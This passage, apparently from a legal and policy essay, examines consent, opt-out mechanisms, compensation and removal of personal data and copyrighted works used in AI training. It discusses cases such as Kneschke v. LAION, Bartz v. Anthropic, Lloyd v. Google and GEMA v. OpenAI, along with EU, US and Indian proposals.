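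A company could not hide its request for consent in its general terms, or make consent a condition of using a service unless the service reasonably needed the data. A successful claimant could recover her actual losses, three times the company's profits from using her data, or $1,000, whichever was greatest. The court could also award punitive damages and order the company to stop. Companies could not use advance agreements to force her into private arbitration or keep her from joining a group lawsuit.

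In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, this is a property rule, and it covers personal data as well as copyright. It would address Litman's fear of the "I accept" box better than most consent laws do, and the fixed minimum would help people whose individual losses are too small to prove. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had to argue about fair use, whereas this claim would depend on whether they had agreed.

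The EDPB set consent aside because a developer cannot ask permission from people it cannot identify. For the same reason, a strict consent rule would amount to a ban on much untargeted scraping. Developers would have to turn to licensed collections, volunteers and older works. Large companies could pay for these more easily than small ones, and people whose writing never entered a licensed collection would have less influence on what models learn. But a ban might be exactly the protection that someone like the narrator's friend wants.

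The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Rights that legislators can rewrite

Supporters of a personality right often say that people cannot trade it away as they can property. This is largely true of private contracts, since no agreement with a developer can end the narrator's protection under the GDPR.

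It is much less true of legislation. The EU Charter allows data processing on any "legitimate basis laid down by law", and legislators decide what those bases are. Between April and October 2026, the member states went from rejecting an AI article to approving one, with no change to the Charter. Legislation like this could change everyone's position at once without any individual bargaining anything away.

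Any restriction of a Charter right must respect the essence of that right and be proportionate, and the Court of Justice can strike down laws that fail to meet these conditions. In 2014 it struck down an EU directive that had made telephone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises a paper in which the law professor Douwe Korff argues that another Omnibus proposal, a narrower definition of personal data, would also breach the Charter. The Council has kept the existing definition.

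Article 88bis would probably be harder to challenge than that redefinition, because it leaves the balancing test in place. A court could interpret the test in a way that complies with the Charter and then find a breach only in particular cases. Court review also comes late. The 2014 ruling came eight years after legislators adopted the directive, and a developer could train many generations of models in that time.

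Schrems's word "expropriation" suggests a comparison with property, which the Charter also protects. The state must normally pay fair compensation when it takes someone's possessions, but nothing similar applies when legislators widen the legal basis for using personal data. This difference is a weaker argument for ownership than it seems, because the Charter also lets legislators regulate how owners use their property. Such regulation can go as far as the text and data mining exception, which gives authors no payment.

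Copyright owners have one extra defence, because international treaties apply the three-step test to new exceptions, and a single legislature cannot easily change those treaties. The EU can change its data protection rules more easily, by an ordinary vote, though the Charter limits those changes. A personality right therefore protects the narrator better than copyright does against a contract she signs when she needs work, but gives her no clear advantage when a government wants to make training easier.

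## Opting out of training

EU law lets a developer rely on the text and data mining exception or on legitimate interest without asking permission, but it gives people a way to refuse in each case. A copyright owner can reserve the right to mine her work. If a developer relies on legitimate interest, the person whose data it uses can object under Article 21 of the GDPR.

| | Copyright reservation | GDPR objection |
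|---|---|---|
| Who can act | The rightholder, often a publisher or agency | The person the data are about |
| Where | In machine-readable form, usually on the website that carries the work | In a request to each developer |
| When | Before the developer copies the work | At any time |
| Reasons | None needed | Grounds relating to her particular situation |
| Effect | The exception no longer applies, so the developer needs a licence | The developer must stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests |
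| Copies already taken | The developer may keep them for as long as the mining requires | The developer must erase them if the objection succeeds |

An author can address every developer with one reservation, while a person who objects to the use of her data first has to find out who has it, because an objection binds only the developer that receives it. But she can still object after a developer has copied her data, whereas an author who reserves her work after it has been copied can affect only new copies, such as those from the next crawl.

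### A photographer's reservation

The leading case on reservations is *Kneschke v. LAION*. LAION, the German non-profit that made the LAION-5B image dataset, downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke in 2021 to check with software whether it matched its caption. The dataset contains links and captions, but not the pictures. The terms of use on the website of Kneschke's picture agency banned automated programs, but only in ordinary prose.

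The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in 2024 under a separate exception for scientific research. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, the judges also thought the agency's ban was probably a valid reservation against other kinds of mining.

On 10 December 2025, the Higher Regional Court disagreed about the ban. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* explains that Kneschke could in principle rely on his agency's reservation, but that it failed because of its form. German legislators had required machine-readable reservations so that mining could run automatically. Technology's Legal Edge's *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025) reports that Kneschke had not shown that software available in the second half of 2021 could read the ban.

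The date matters because software has since become much better at reading prose. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Advocate General Szpunar, in the *Like Company* case, accepted robots.txt as a suitable way to reserve rights. He also accepted Google-Extended, a name that site owners can list in robots.txt to keep their pages out of Gemini's training. He thought that even terms of use could be enough if current crawlers reliably understood them.

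On that view, the same written ban on scraping could fail against a crawl in 2021 but succeed against one in 2026. A company whose models summarise contracts would struggle to argue that its software couldn't interpret the ban. It might still argue that its crawler fetched the picture without opening the page with the terms. It is therefore safer for an author to use robots.txt as well.

Even a valid reservation would not have helped Kneschke, because rightholders cannot opt out of the research exception, and both courts thought LAION qualified for it. A company that uses LAION's links to download the pictures for training makes its own copies, so it needs its own exception.

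Kneschke appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case on 3 September 2026, according to CEPIC's *German federal court to hear landmark AI training copyright case*. Six days later, Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) reported that the judges were poised to send questions to the EU's Court of Justice, including what makes a reservation machine-readable. The German judges are due to announce their decision on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). If they refer the case, authors will probably wait more than a year for an answer.

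### Whether crawlers obey robots.txt

A valid reservation also has to reach the developer's crawler, and the crawler has to follow it. Robots.txt began in 1994 as a voluntary guideline. In a 2024 position paper, OpenAI called it an incomplete solution because many creators do not control the websites where their work appears. A novelist, for example, cannot edit the robots.txt file of a site that quotes three pages of her book.

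The evidence on compliance with opt-outs is mixed. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues at Sony AI review some of it in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026). A 2025 study they cite, by Kim and colleagues, found that bots complied less with stricter robots.txt rules and that many seldom checked the file. Some bots also posed as other bots that faced fewer restrictions. Another study found hundreds of millions of items with copyright or do-not-scrape notices in CommonPool, a large dataset of images and captions.

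TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, reported that about 13% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% in late 2024. TollBit benefits if publishers think robots.txt is failing. Its figures also include requests from bots that fetch pages to answer a user's question, so they don't show how often companies ignored the file when collecting training data.

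Site owners have had to write separate rules for each company's crawler, so they can refuse only the companies they have heard of. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, proposed a single robots.txt rule for AI training in general. The rule can cover a whole site or only certain pages (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). In the draft's example, a site refuses training on everything except a press kit.

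All four companies support the rule, but none had put it into effect when they announced it. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, and Google plans to start early that year. They also interpret it differently. At Google, the rule will keep a site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages, so a blogger who wants readers to find her that way will have to accept training too. Her position in ordinary Google search results will not change.

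Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, notes that publishers would still depend on companies to honour the opt-out rule. In the EU, however, if a court accepted the rule as machine-readable, a developer that ignored it would lose the text and data mining exception and might infringe copyright. An American author who used the rule would still have to defeat a fair use defence.

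An author who opts out also has to find out whether a developer has ignored her opt-out. Cornelißen reports that Szpunar pointed to the AI Act, which makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training data. The publishers' association News Media Europe considers the official template for these summaries far too superficial for this kind of check. Jensen (2026), in *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, records the association's demand that developers disclose every domain they scrape. Such a list would help a blogger with her own domain more than a novelist whose book appears on many sites.

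### Objecting under the GDPR

Article 21 is more demanding for both the person objecting and the developer. The person must give grounds relating to her particular situation. A general dislike of AI may not be enough, but a post that reveals an illness or a past address should be. The developer must then show compelling grounds that override her interests. This is a higher standard than the balancing test it applied before training, which an ordinary legitimate interest could satisfy.

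The developer normally has a month to respond to a person who opts out. She can ask it to restrict its use of her data until it has decided whether its grounds for using the data outweigh her objection. If they don't, it must erase the data.

The developer may refuse to act on a person's request if it shows that it cannot tell which data are hers. Someone who posted under a nickname might have to prove it was hers, which would give the developer more personal data than it had before.

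### Meta's objection form

Meta's plan to train on public posts, which the Cologne court allowed, shows how objections can work on a large scale. Meta announced on 14 April 2025 that it would notify EU users in its apps and by email, with a link to an objection form. Training was due to start on 27 May, so users had at most about six weeks to object.

The form covered users' public posts and comments and their conversations with Meta's AI assistant. Meta said it would not train on private messages between friends and family. It also promised to honour every objection, including those received before an earlier version of the plan was paused in 2024. This went further than Article 21, which would have let Meta weigh each person's reasons.

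A user who missed the deadline could still object. Her objection could keep her posts out of later training, but it could not remove them from a model Meta had already trained.

The form also did little for people who appeared in other users' posts. Meta acknowledged in its privacy notice that it might still use information about someone who had objected, or who had no account, if another user mentioned them in a caption or shared a photograph of them. Matching an objection to an account was much easier than finding every post about a person, which would require name searches or face recognition and raise further privacy problems.

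### The narrator's novel and posts

The narrator can reserve the rights to her novel if she still owns the copyright. If she assigned it to her publisher, the publisher decides. Either of them could put a reservation on a website they control and in the e-book file, but could do little about other sites. Article 21 would hardly help with the novel, since most of the text is not about her.

She has better options for her blog. If she runs the site herself, she can refuse crawlers in robots.txt and object to any developer that already has her posts, on the ground that the posts describe her illness. If she posted on a large platform, the platform controls robots.txt and may have its own licensing deals.

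Her friend cannot reserve the post because she did not write it. She has strong grounds to object, but she would first have to learn that the post existed and which developers had copied it. Her most practical option may be to ask the narrator to take it down, which would prevent new copies but would not affect existing ones.

### Why defaults decide most outcomes

Most people never change a default. *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), by the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, gives a well-known example from organ donation. In Germany, where people had to sign up, about 12% had agreed to donate. In neighbouring Austria, where the law presumed consent, more than 99% counted as donors. Germans and Austrians are very unlikely to have differed that much in what they wanted.

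Opting out of training is harder than opting out of organ donation, because a person may have to do it for every developer and every site, without being told they need to. People who have already opted out may have to do so again. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, points out that no existing robots.txt rule counts as the new shared opt-out preference, even one that tells all crawlers to stay away. Rijo reports that Microsoft will also stop recognising its older opt-out tags on 1 March 2027. A blogger who added those tags in 2024 and does nothing more will then lose her opt-out from Microsoft's training.

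A low number of objections is poor evidence that people approve. In a 2025 survey of German Meta users that noyb commissioned, only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI. The survey may overstate opposition, because noyb campaigns against such uses and people often tell pollsters that they care about privacy but do nothing to protect it. Even so, the gap between that 7% and the share of users who did not object is too large to treat silence as agreement.

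Calabresi and Melamed's point about expensive bargaining applies here too. When changing the default takes effort, the law largely decides the outcome by choosing who must make that effort. Jensen objects that the EU put this burden on copyright owners without compensating them. The committee's draft resolution called on European governments to declare that the text and data mining exception does not cover AI training. Developers would then need copyright owners' permission unless another exception applied.

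### What opt-in would cost

Under opt-in, developers would have to find and persuade the owners, and they would lose the material of everyone who refused or never replied. This loss is easier to measure than the work of getting permission.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan and colleagues trained small models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without data from the websites that had opted out by January 2025. Leaving those sites out barely affected the models' general knowledge but reduced their performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine, where a few major publishers hold much of the best material.

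This suggests that developers can respect the opt-outs people have made so far without making their models much worse. It is weaker evidence about opt-in, which would also remove the much larger number of sites whose owners never expressed a preference. Kandpal and colleagues came closer to testing opt-in with *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025). They collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and trained two models on it, each with seven billion weights. The models performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text.

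That is a respectable result, but Llama 2 came out in 2023 and is far behind the models of late 2026. Nobody has shown whether a developer could build one of today's strongest models from such a collection, though the growing use of synthetic data makes it harder to rule out. The model that generates those data would also have to be trained only on opted-in material, or unlicensed material would still indirectly shape the new model.

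Loss of breadth in the data is a more serious problem. Longpre and colleagues found in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that robots.txt rules had come to fully restrict at least 28% of the most actively maintained and important sources in C4, a widely used web dataset, mostly within a year. If careful publishers opt out and careless ones do nothing, an opt-out system already shifts the data towards worse sources. An opt-in system could also narrow the data, especially for languages with few openly licensed texts.

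The case for opt-in is strongest where asking permission is easy or the possible harm is serious. A developer can negotiate with a biomedical publisher, and it can ask its own users on screen whether it may train on their chats. It can't ask the author of every old forum post, so an opt-in rule like the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would usually amount to a ban on training on those posts.

### Consent when a model is used

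Both opt-in and opt-out force a person to decide about every future use at once. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) gives the example of a voice actor who agrees to let a company use his recordings for audiobook narration. A model trained on those recordings could later endorse a politician or give financial advice in his voice. He could not have foreseen all these uses when he agreed, and he cannot effectively withdraw once the company has trained the model.

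Hutiri and colleagues therefore propose an additional check when someone uses the model. A rightholder would state which uses of her work, style or likeness she accepts, and the system would refuse anything else. She could change her mind later or give permission for a limited time. The proposal has three main parts:

1. A "user intent agent" reads the request and picks out any specific work or person it refers to.
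2. An "opt-in agent" works out whether anyone has rights in them and compares the request with the conditions those people have set.
3. A "consent registry" stores the conditions. Any work or person missing from the registry counts as a refusal.

In one example, a user asks for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. Grimes has allowed people to use her voice with their own original songs, but not with someone else's. The system therefore refuses and suggests a request she would permit. Even if she had allowed this use, the system would have refused because the song is not in the registry.

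The proposal suits music, where users often name what they want and the industry already keeps detailed records of rights. Hutiri and colleagues admit that nobody has established how accurately software could do the checks. A user might get round them by describing Grimes's voice without naming her. Someone would have to run the registry across countries with different laws, and decide what happens when a singer agrees and a songwriter refuses. Famous artists might benefit more than obscure ones, because users are more likely to ask for them by name.

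The check also works only if a company controls access to the model, since anyone who downloads published weights can run them without the check. It can only catch uses that refer to somebody. If a model uses what it learned from the narrator's novel to improve a stranger's business letter, the request will not mention her, so the check will have nothing to look up.

For the same reason, consent at output cannot fully replace control over training. It would protect the narrator's voice better than her prose, and it would be an awkward way to protect her friend. To block questions about the friend's illness, a registry would need the friend's name and some way to distinguish her from others with the same name. The friend would have to give personal data to a new database to keep a model from revealing information from the blog in its training data.

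## Payment

If the narrator can't keep her material out of training, she may at least want to be paid for it. Authors have won one very large payment from an AI developer, the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in *Bartz*, but people who hold no copyright have won nothing comparable.

### The Anthropic settlement

Anthropic's payment settled a claim about pirated copies from two online collections, LibGen and PiLiMi. It was not a payment for training, which Judge Alsup had already found to be fair use in the three plaintiffs' case. In the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites Anthropic's statement that neither collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially.

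The judge approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. By April, authors and publishers had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 books on the official list, or 91.3%. In most American class actions the figure is around 10%, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. The judge also cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.5 million. That left roughly $3,100 for each claimed book, according to a calculation quoted in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The first $2,203.56 was due in the week of 23 November. The rest will follow because Anthropic has listed its shares on the stock market, which obliges it to pay the remaining money into the fund within 30 days.

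The sum is large because US copyright law offers "statutory damages", which an owner who registered her work in time can claim without proving that she lost anything. These damages usually range from $750 to $150,000. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* notes that Anthropic faced a theoretical liability of more than $70 billion at the top rate. The authors who settled got about four times the usual minimum and a fiftieth of the maximum.

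Nobody was paid for most of the pirated files. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and it had to have been registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to come either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million files, some of them duplicates, and fewer than half a million works met these conditions. Some authors received nothing because their publishers had failed to register their books. Macmillan has offered to compensate its own authors for the loss.

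Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) says that the most substantial objections came from people outside the settlement. The judge would not consider these objections because the people who made them had given up no rights and could still sue.

For trade and university press books, the author and publisher split the money equally unless one of them shows that their contract sets a different split. An author who published the book herself, or whose rights have returned to her, keeps all of it. Textbook authors have no default split and must rely on their contracts. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, so it could receive about $21 million. The equal split follows a common clause in publishing contracts about money from copyright lawsuits, and an author who has granted a publisher exclusive rights is no longer the only owner. Many authors still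 resent the split because the publishers did not write the books. The narrator would get nothing for her blog, chats or voice, and about $1,550 for her novel if it is on the list and still in print with her publisher.

In return, claimants gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books. They kept any claims about what its models produce and about anything it did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. Some objectors wanted a licensing scheme, credit for sources in Claude's answers, or the deletion of Anthropic's models, but the judge said these requests went beyond the case.

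Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is weak evidence of what permission to train is worth. It shows what a company will pay to avoid a trial over piracy when the law sets high damages for each copy. Rightsholders opted out for only 1,802 works, but the high claim rate doesn't prove that the others were content, since they had little to gain by refusing a cheque. Charles Graeber, one of the three original plaintiffs, told NPR that he was proud of getting "a meaningful number" out of Anthropic, but he hesitated to call the outcome an all-out win (*Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, 2026).

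### Why one person's data fetch so little

The $1.5 billion was enough for large payments because so few works qualified. If Anthropic had divided it among a billion people whose posts, photographs and chats might be useful for training, each would have received $1.50. Paying them $100 each would have cost $100 billion.

A larger fund would help, but there is also a reason why a developer would offer any one person very little. It comes out clearly in the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint gain that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Imagine that people hand over their data one at a time, and credit each person with whatever her data add to the total. What she adds depends on who came before her, so the rule takes the average over every possible order. For a person *i* in a group of *n* people, her share is

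φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is any group that leaves her out, |S| is the number of people in it, and v(S) is the value of that group's data. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before her, and the second is the value she adds when she joins S. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one.

Suppose A and B hold identical data worth 6, and C holds different data worth 4. Together the data are worth 10, because the second copy of A and B's data adds nothing. The three people can arrive in six orders:

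| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A and B each get 3 and C gets 4, for a total of 10. But if A alone withdraws, B and C's data are still worth 10, so the developer loses nothing and has no reason to pay A. The same is true of B, and if they bargain separately, each can undercut the other until the price is close to zero. If A and B withdraw together, the developer loses 6.

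Online writing often overlaps like this. Thousands of people have described the same illness or reviewed the same phone. If a thousand people held the data worth 6, each person's Shapley share would be 0.006. Such small shares are the best argument for the data unions that supporters of "data as labour" want, because a union can threaten to withdraw everyone's data at once. Overlap also explains why C does better. A publisher of medical journals, or one of the few people who write online in a small language, has data that a developer can't easily get elsewhere.

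The Shapley value is a standard of fairness and doesn't predict what a developer would pay. It would also be very hard to use, because an exact calculation would need the value of a model trained on each possible group's data, and thirty people can form more than a billion groups. In *Data Shapley* (2019), the computer scientists Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou estimated the shares by sampling some of the orders in which data can be added, which works for small models. Repeating the training of a frontier model thousands of times isn't feasible, so any real scheme would need a much cruder estimate.

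People could also exploit this split by opening extra accounts. If A opened a second account with the same data, three accounts would share the 6 equally, so A would receive 4 and B's share would fall to 2.

A more basic limitation is that the calculation measures only what data are worth to the developer. Information about the illness of the narrator's friend adds almost nothing to a model, but the friend might lose a job if it were disclosed. A payment based on the information's value to the developer would not cover most of what the friend stands to lose.

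### What personality rights pay

Data protection law bases payment on harm to the person. The GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial loss and for non-financial damage such as distress, but European courts have disagreed about how much they have to prove.

In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice made it easier to win compensation for a data leak. Unknown people had fed phone numbers into a Facebook search tool to find out whose they were, and in 2021 somebody posted data on about 533 million users online. One user sued Facebook's owner, Meta, for failing to protect him. The appeal court in Cologne rejected his claim because he had not shown enough harm. The federal judges held that losing control of personal data, even briefly, is itself damage, so he did not have to show misuse of his data or any other noticeable consequence. They sent the case back and suggested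 about €100 for the loss of control alone.

That is more than $1.50. The leak affected about six million people in Germany, so Meta would owe €600 million if all of them claimed successfully. But each person has to bring a claim or join a group action to be paid, and few will go to court for €100.

If a developer trained on the narrator's blog, the ruling would help her friend more than the narrator, who had made her own health data public.

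The UK Supreme Court had reached the opposite result in *Lloyd v. Google* in 2021. Google had secretly tracked iPhone users in 2011 and 2012 by bypassing the privacy settings of Apple's Safari browser. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued on behalf of more than four million people in England and Wales. He wanted a uniform sum for each person so that nobody would have to give evidence about their own browsing, and his lawyers suggested £750, or about £3 billion in total.

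The court unanimously refused. Under the Data Protection Act 1998, which applied at the time, claimants could get compensation only if they showed that a breach had caused them financial loss or distress. That would vary between someone Google had tracked for months and someone who had visited a single site. Lloyd also argued that Google should pay whatever each user could have charged for permission, much as a trespasser may have to pay for using somebody's land. The judges replied that the fee would be nothing if they knew only the bare minimum that was true of every user.

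Lloyd could have asked the court to decide only whether Google had broken the law, and left people to claim damages afterwards. But the company funding his case would have earned nothing from that first stage. The ruling therefore made lawsuits like his hard to finance, even though Google's conduct had affected millions of people. The court did not decide what the GDPR requires, so its reading of the older law is not a direct answer to the German judges.

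Fixed minimum damages explain the difference in payment better than the distinction between property and personality does. US copyright law has a fixed minimum, and the law in *Lloyd* did not. Illinois has a fixed minimum for a personality right. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of somebody's face, and sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent breach and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about its photo-tagging tool under this law, and about 1.6 million people received roughly $400 each. That is less than an author gets under the Anthropic settlement, but people could qualify without having written a book.

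Even a fixed minimum doesn't help if the company cannot pay. Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from websites to build a search engine that identifies people by their faces. The claims against it, many of them under the Illinois law, could have bankrupted it many times over. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave the claimants a 23% stake in the company instead of cash. The stake was worth about $52 million at the company's January 2024 valuation. The claimants get their money if Clearview lists its shares or is sold, or if a court-appointed official sells the stake or demands a share of the company's revenue.

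More than twenty state attorneys general objected to Clearview's settlement, partly because it did not stop the company from using people's faces. The judge answered that a bankrupt company would have paid the claimants little or nothing. But the settlement gives people who sued Clearview for using their faces a financial interest in the company's success.

### Paying people without individual sales

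If individual sales bring in so little, lawmakers could change what people have to sell, or require developers to pay without any sale.

The first approach, which Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) propose in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, is to give copyright owners a new exclusive right to license AI training, called a "learnright". Developers could no longer defend training as fair use, because the law would give owners this right directly. They argue that AI systems process text far faster and more cheaply than any human reader, and can then undercut the people they learned from. For example, a news site may lose readers to a chatbot that paraphrases its articles without infringing copyright. Pasquale and his co-authors expect market bargaining to divide revenue reasonably.

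A learnright would settle the uncertainty left by *Bartz* and *Kadrey* and let authors refuse to have their work used for training. Most objections concern who could afford it. *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) reports that large AI companies already sign exclusive deals with publishers, which puts material out of reach of smaller developers and researchers. It also warns that clearly licensed works are unlikely to be a representative sample, so models trained only on licensed material may inherit its gaps. Owners would also be hard to find. An audit cited in the paper found missing, wrong or ambiguous licence information for about 65% of datasets, and fewer than one in a thousand items in LAION-5B had any licence information.

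Lawmakers could answer some of these criticisms of exclusive licensing by banning exclusive deals, but that would not help the individual author much. The Shapley example applies to a learnright as well, because a developer can skip one thriller if it can license a thousand others. The author can also sign the right away. A publisher in a strong position would add a learnright clause to its standard contract, as Litman expected companies to do with ownership of personal data.

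A right to payment that authors cannot waive would address the contract problem. Under European law since 1992, authors and performers who transfer the rental right in a film or recording keep an unwaivable right to fair payment. Jenkins (2025), in *A Principle of Artistic Data Sovereignty*, supports a right to payment for training that would belong to authors, not to the companies that invest in their work. She would make it a limitation on copyright, so developers could train on works without permission but would have to pay.

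Jenkins bases her proposal on something close to personhood, since she treats a work as an extension of its author. But she doesn't think authors should have to prove that a developer trained on their particular work. Instead, the law would assume that generative AI relies on the contribution of the creative community as a whole. This avoids the difficulty authors have had proving their claims in court. But it also separates the payment from the individual author whose personality was supposed to justify it, and somebody would still have to decide how to divide the money.

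Germany's levy on copying devices shows how contested the split between authors and publishers can become. Device makers pay the levy, and the collecting society VG Wort distributes the writers' share. For years it passed a fixed part of that money, often half, to publishers. The Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that it could not do this, because the money belonged to the authors. In 2021 legislators let publishers share in it again but reserved at least two-thirds for authors. This statutory minimum gives writers there a larger share than the equal split in the Anthropic settlement.

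India's proposal goes furthest in replacing individual bargaining. In December 2025 a government committee recommended a mandatory licence that would let developers train on any copyright work they could lawfully access. Owners could not refuse, and the committee thought an opt-out would do little for small creators. Developers would pay a percentage of their revenue from the resulting systems, at a rate set by a government-appointed body, and a single organisation would collect the royalties and pass them on. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms this is a liability rule.

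Nasscom, India's technology industry association, dissented. It wanted an exception for text and data mining, with a right to opt out, and saw compulsory royalties as a burden on innovation. Authors have the opposite complaint, that a novelist who objects to AI on principle would have to accept a fee she never wanted. Payments could also be small. If a developer earned $20 billion and paid 2%, the fund would hold $400 million, or $4 for each of 100 million rightsholders. The collecting body could pay more for works it judged more valuable, but it would then need some version of the calculation that is impractical for large models.

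Basing the royalty on revenue would help small companies, because a start-up with no sales would owe nothing. Under a learnright, it would have to buy licences before it had earned anything.

Jensen's committee suggested something between a free market and a state-set price. Its draft resolution would let either side demand binding arbitration when negotiations fail. Each side would name a final figure, and the arbitrator would have to choose one of them. This discourages extreme demands, since the arbitrator will probably pick the more reasonable figure. The method suits a dispute between a newspaper group and Google, but a blogger would need a collecting society to negotiate for her.

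All these schemes pay people for works, so the narrator's friend would receive nothing, and neither would most people whose chats or photographs a developer uses under its own terms of service. A government could reach them by taxing AI companies and paying everyone equally. But that would be a way of sharing wealth, and people could deserve a share whether or not a model had ever used their data.

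### Whether payment protects anyone

One answer is that payment protects people by making misuse expensive. The economic case for ownership that Samuelson described applies to damages too. A company that expects to pay €100 to each of six million people has reason to fix the search tool that exposed them. The total matters more for this purpose than each person's share, so a $1.5 billion bill can change how a developer gets its books even if each claimant's cheque is small. After the Anthropic settlement, other developers can estimate what using a pirate library could cost them. The prospect of payment also gives lawyers a reason to take cases that a regulator may never reach.

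A company that can pay for an intrusion may come to see it as something it has bought. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported this effect among parents at ten day-care centres in Haifa. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for collecting children late. Late arrivals there rose, eventually to about twice the earlier level, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently stopped seeing lateness as an imposition on the teachers and begun to treat the extra care as a service they could buy.

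The parallel with AI developers is imperfect. Parents may have felt guilty before the fine, whereas a company is more likely to have been comparing costs all along. A much larger fine would also presumably have made the parents arrive on time, so the study is better evidence against small payments than against payments in general. A royalty of a few dollars per person, for permission to use everything that person has ever posted, would be a small payment. It would also put the most pressure on people who need the money, which was part of Radin's worry about selling things that are close to the self.

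The right answer depends partly on whether the person can still make the company stop. Marlene Dietrich's daughter could claim damages and also sue to stop the sales. The claimants against Clearview got a stake in the company while it went on using their faces. Under India's plan, nobody could refuse as long as the developer paid.

How well payment compensates someone also depends on what they have lost. An author whose book a developer pirated has mainly lost a sale or a licence fee, and $3,000 may be several times that amount. If a model had learned the diagnosis of the narrator's friend, €100 would help her much less. The model might still reveal her illness to the next person who asked, so she would probably prefer that the developer remove the information.

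## Removing a person's material from a trained model

A developer can delete the blog post about the friend's illness from its dataset like any other file. It can remove the post from the model only if the model contains it, and European courts and regulators disagree about how to tell whether it does.

### Song lyrics and photographs

GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine popular songs. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?" with web search switched off, and received recognisable versions, some with invented words.

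In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the judges of LG München I concluded that the models had memorised the song lyrics, which were too long and complex to appear by chance. OpenAI argued that users could provoke a model into producing such text. Its lawyers demonstrated this with thirteen riddles whose answers formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the demonstration supported GEMA, whose lawyers had obtained the lyrics with simpler prompts.

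The judges then held that a memorised lyric is a copy. EU law protects authors against copying in any form, and an MP3 file counts as a copy even though it leaves out part of the recording. GEMA did not have to show which weights held which song. The text and data mining exception did not apply, because it covers copies made to prepare for an analysis, and a lyric left in the finished model serves no further analysis. Advocate General Szpunar's provisional view that training generally falls within the exception may help OpenAI somewhat on appeal.

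The same court went further in July 2026, when GEMA won most of its case against the music generator Suno. SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) reports that GEMA needed between four and 176 prompts per work to get the outputs it complained about. The judges still found that the model contained the compositions. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, the court ordered Suno to stop storing the works as parameters and to stop offering that model in Germany.

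GEMA lost only its personality rights claim in the OpenAI case, the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. It had complained that the chatbot attributed garbled lyrics to the songwriters. The judges said this affected the songwriters' professional lives, where personality rights protect them only against serious effects such as stigma. The friend would have a stronger claim, since her illness is part of her private life.

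The High Court in London had reached the opposite result a week before the OpenAI judgment. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. According to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show a link to the UK. It argued instead that the model was itself an infringing copy, which Stability had imported. The judge rejected this argument, writing that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of patterns learned in training (quoted in Wiggin, 2025).

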